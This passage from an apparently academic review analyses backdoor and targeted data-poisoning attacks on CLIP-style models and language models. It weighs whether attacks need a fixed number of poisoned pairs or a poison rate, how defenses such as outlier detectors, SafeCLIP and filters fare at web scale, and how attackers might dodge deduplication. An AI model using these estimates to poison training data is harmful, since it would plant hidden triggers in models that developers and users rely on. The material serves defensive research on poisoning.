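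However, the datasets differ in more than size. People wrote captions for the MSCOCO images, while the CC3M captions come from the web. For Visual Genome, Yang and colleagues merged five descriptions of image regions into one caption. They also drew a random ImageNet class for each attack, and some of those classes may hardly appear in the smaller datasets. Training for 48 epochs took about 15,000 steps on MSCOCO and 281,000 on CC3M. The patch did worse on Visual Genome than on MSCOCO despite a slightly higher count, so count alone can't explain the results either. The two CC3M datasets make a fairer comparison, but the patch worked on every image in both.

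Huang and colleagues used the same poison rates on CC3M and CC12M. The success rate was about 20 points higher on CC12M for the photo filter and the overlay, 8.5 points higher for warping, and a few points lower for periodic stripes and the label-consistent attack. The higher success rates fit the count hypothesis, since CC12M contained several times as many poisoned pairs, but a model trained on more data may also learn any visual pattern better.

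Together, these results suggest that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned pairs, which a small dataset may not contain even at a high poison rate. They don't show whether that number stays the same in very large datasets.

### Targeted poisoning in 400 million pairs

The backdoor experiments compared so far all used pretraining datasets of about 12 million pairs or fewer. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pretrained on the poisoned LAION-400M, but only with targeted poisoning. They used 1,000 poisoned pairs for each of ten photographs, and their model assigned six of the photographs to the attacker's class.

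Under the count hypothesis, the attack should have succeeded more often. In RoCLIP's tests on a million pairs, 50 poisoned pairs per image were enough for 15 of 16 images. If 1,000 pairs had the same chance of success and the ten outcomes were independent, six or fewer successes would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The rate hypothesis fits better. A thousand pairs among 400 million is the same rate as seven or eight in CC3M, where three poisoned pairs had a success rate of 40%.

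Carlini and Terzis's results for targeted poisoning also don't support the count hypothesis. Their attacks succeeded less often with 15 poisoned pairs in YFCC-15M (20%) than with 3 in CC3M (40%), although the difference could be due to chance.

In both comparisons, other things changed along with dataset size. The LAION-400M model had a different type of image encoder, and all its targets shared one training run, so their outcomes were probably correlated. Poisoning succeeded more often in another test from the same run, where 90% of the harmless photographs triggered an image generator's safety filter.

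Extra clean data probably also interferes more with targeted poisoning than with a backdoor. If the target is a photograph of a parked car, a larger dataset contains more correctly captioned cars, which train the model to embed the photograph near "car". A backdoor's trigger patch appears in no clean images, so extra clean data doesn't train the model to associate the patch with something other than "banana". Targeted poisoning could therefore depend partly on the poison rate, while backdoors depend mostly on the number of poisoned pairs. No experiment has tested this by comparing the two attacks across several dataset sizes.

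### Poisoned pairs per batch

Larger datasets usually come with larger batches. If B is the batch size, a batch contains an average of B × n/N poisoned pairs. The next table compares two published experiments with two hypothetical attacks at OpenAI's batch size of 32,768:

| Setting | Batch size | Poisoned pairs per batch | Batches with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, 75 pairs in 3 million | 128 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
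| Carlini and Terzis, 300 pairs in 3 million | 1,024 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 300 pairs in 400 million | 32,768 | 0.025 | 2.4% |
| 40,000 pairs in 400 million | 32,768 | 3.3 | 96% |

With 300 poisoned pairs in 400 million, about one training step in 41 would include a poisoned pair. Poisoned steps were rarer in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, at one in 313, and the backdoor still worked on 95% of images. Long gaps between poisoned batches therefore don't by themselves prevent a backdoor from working.

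Results may differ at web scale partly because each poisoned pair contributes less to the loss in a larger batch. The loss is an average over the batch, so a pair's weight is 1/128 in the smaller batch and 1/32,768 in the larger one, which is 256 times smaller. The average over the larger batch also varies less from step to step, by a factor of roughly 16 (the square root of 256). Relative to that random variation, the poisoned pair's contribution is about 16 times smaller.

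The contrastive loss partly works in the other direction. Suppose an image is equally dissimilar to every caption except its own. To give its own caption a probability of 50%, the model needs a similarity advantage of

$$s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{other}} = \tau \ln(B-1)$$

At the same temperature τ, this is about twice as large for a batch of 32,768 as for one of 128. A larger batch therefore pulls a triggered image towards its banana caption for longer.

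But a large batch also contains more captions about bananas. If these captions are as common as in CC3M, a batch of 32,768 would have about 16 clean ones, and the loss treats all of them as wrong captions for the triggered image. At a poison rate of 0.01%, it would also treat the captions of the two or three other poisoned pairs as wrong. The net effect is hard to predict, and none of the pretraining studies compared so far varied only the batch size.

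### Would the defenses still work?

Huang and colleagues' outlier detector uses its own batches of 2,048 pairs, so the training batch size has no direct effect on it. With 300 poisoned pairs in 400 million, a poisoned image would share its batch with another poisoned image only 0.15% of the time, and its nearest neighbours would almost always be clean. That should make detection easier if the model has learned the trigger.

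If the detector performed as well as it did for the patch on CC3M, it could catch 95% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 0.25% of the clean ones. A defender would remove 285 poisoned pairs and a million clean ones, leaving 15 poisoned pairs. Losing 0.25% of the data would hardly affect accuracy. But the lowest poison rate Huang and colleagues tested was 0.01%, more than 100 times the rate in this example.

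The choice between rate and count also changes how to read a scaling test of SafeCLIP. Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how many poisoned pairs passed its initial sorting in three datasets with a poison rate of 0.05%. The last column converts their percentages into pairs:

| Pairs in the dataset | Share placed in the safe set | Poisoned pairs in the safe set, as a share of the dataset | Poisoned pairs in the safe set |
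|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.25% | 0.00176% | about 2 |
| 1 million | 11.38% | 0.000375% | about 4 |
| 3 million | 17.79% | 0.000606% | about 18 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the percentages that SafeCLIP can protect large datasets. But the number of poisoned pairs in the safe set rose at each step. At the percentage measured for CC3M, about 2,400 poisoned pairs would enter the safe set in a dataset of 400 million. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than the percentage, SafeCLIP could become less effective as datasets grow, even if it sorts just as accurately. The 18 poisoned pairs in CC3M's safe set did no measurable harm, since the attacks on the finished model still failed.

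### What else changes with scale

With 30 epochs, 300 poisoned pairs produce 9,000 exposures, whatever the size of the dataset. Someone who trains on billions of pairs may have enough compute for only a few epochs. With six epochs, the same pairs would produce only 1,800 exposures, so an attacker might need more pairs even if the count hypothesis is right for a fixed number of epochs.

Carlini and Terzis also planted backdoors in models of different sizes. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, and one with 5 million learned it only in some runs. With 30 million parameters, the z-score was between 5.1 and 5.9 in every run. Larger models may therefore be easier to poison, which would help an attacker at web scale. But the z-score can't show whether the trend continues much further, because it would be only about 6.6 even if all the triggered images had identical embeddings,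 given the similarities Carlini and Terzis report for ordinary images.

**Clean accuracy.** OpenAI's ResNet-50 model has about three times the zero-shot accuracy of the models trained on CC3M. A more accurate model better recognizes the real contents of a triggered image, which works against the patch's effect on the embedding. It also represents the concept "banana" more precisely, which could make the attacker's captions more effective. Bansal and colleagues showed that a model of this quality can learn a backdoor quickly in fine-tuning, but they used a poison rate of 0.3%.

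**Duplicates and filters.** Targeted poisoning repeats one image many times, so removing duplicate images could reduce hundreds of poisoned pairs to one. Carlini and Terzis argue that attackers can avoid this by changing each copy slightly. A backdoor attack uses a different image in every pair, so removing duplicates should affect it less. Filters that compare images with their captions are a more serious problem for the attacker. In the test by Li and colleagues described earlier, such a filter removed 97.4% of the patched pairs, which would leave about 8 out of 300. For a filtered dataset, the relevant count is the number of poisoned pairs that remain.

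### Evidence from language models

The best evidence for the count hypothesis comes from models that process only text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random tokens followed the phrase. They trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each combination of settings.

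The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of 50 as a success, and with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 in every model.

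Most of these comparisons change the size of the model and the dataset together. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could compensate for the extra clean data. This weakens the analogy with CLIP, because researchers can train the same ResNet-50 on 3 million or 400 million pairs. In a more relevant comparison, Souly and colleagues kept model size fixed and trained each of the two smaller models on half, one and two times the standard amount of data for its size. Attack success was again similar. Those datasets span only a fourfold range, while LAION-400M is more than 130 times the size of CC3M.

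They also tested whether earlier training on clean data makes a model harder to poison. They took three checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway and near the end. They then trained each on batches that contained only poisoned text. At the same learning rate, all three took about four batches to learn to switch from English to German.

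In another experiment, they changed the share of poisoned examples in each batch. At shares as high as 25% or 50%, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and that putting many poisoned examples into one step wastes some of them. If the same is true of CLIP, few of 300 poisoned pairs in 400 million would be wasted, because nearly all of the 300 would be in different batches.

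In fine-tuning, the learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Attacks on GPT-3.5 reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The CLIP studies of patch backdoors also used very different learning rates, so anyone comparing two of them could easily mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of dataset size.

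Souly and colleagues summarized the GPT-3.5 results with a formula for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the experiments found, so the formula predicts the exact count poorly, but it shows how little the count depends on dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

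CLIP might behave differently from a language model for several reasons. Each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 random tokens, so 250 documents gave the language model about 160,000 tokens to learn from. In CLIP, 300 pairs over 30 epochs contribute only 18,000 loss terms, two for each exposure. The gibberish attack also succeeds as soon as the language model's output breaks down. A CLIP backdoor has to move an image closer to one class description than to 999 others, and the attacker doesn't control how the victim writes those descriptions.

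*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives another reason for caution about extrapolation. It studies how much random poisoning harms a language model's performance on clean text. In its experiments, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately $C\varepsilon^a$, where ε is the poison rate and C and a are fitted to the results. Both fitted values changed with model size and training time. The paper doesn't measure backdoor success, so it doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues. Backdoor success could depend on the number of poisoned examples even if general damage depends on the poison rate.

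Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model exactly. In it, the exponent a depends on the amount of data per parameter and on q, which is higher when extreme values in the data are rarer. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if data and parameters grow together, but 2 − 2/q if data are far more plentiful. For q = 3, a tenfold reduction in the poison rate would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second. Even in this simple model, then, a trend measured at one ratio of data to parameters can be wrong at another. Training the same CLIP encoder on 400 million pairs instead of 3 million raises that ratio by a factor of more than 130.

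### What a direct test would cost

Published training times give a rough price for a backdoor experiment on 400 million pairs. The last column assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, with the same encoder and number of epochs:

| Published run | Pairs | GPU-hours | Estimated GPU-hours for 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, CC3M | 3 million | 100 | 13,000 |
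| Carlini and Terzis, YFCC-15M | 15 million | 600 | 16,000 |
| Huang and colleagues, CC3M | 2.3 million | 100 | 17,000 |
| Huang and colleagues, CC12M | about 12 million | 400 | 13,000 |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, one model would cost about $26,000 to $34,000, not counting storing and downloading the images. Training 32 models, as Carlini and Terzis did for each poison rate in their main backdoor experiment, would take more than 400,000 GPU-hours and cost around a million dollars. A large AI company could easily afford a few such runs, but they are expensive by the standards of this literature. Huang and colleagues estimate that reproducing their entire study, including the attacks, detectors and retrained models, would take about 6,700 GPU-hours, roughly half of what one model at this scale would need.
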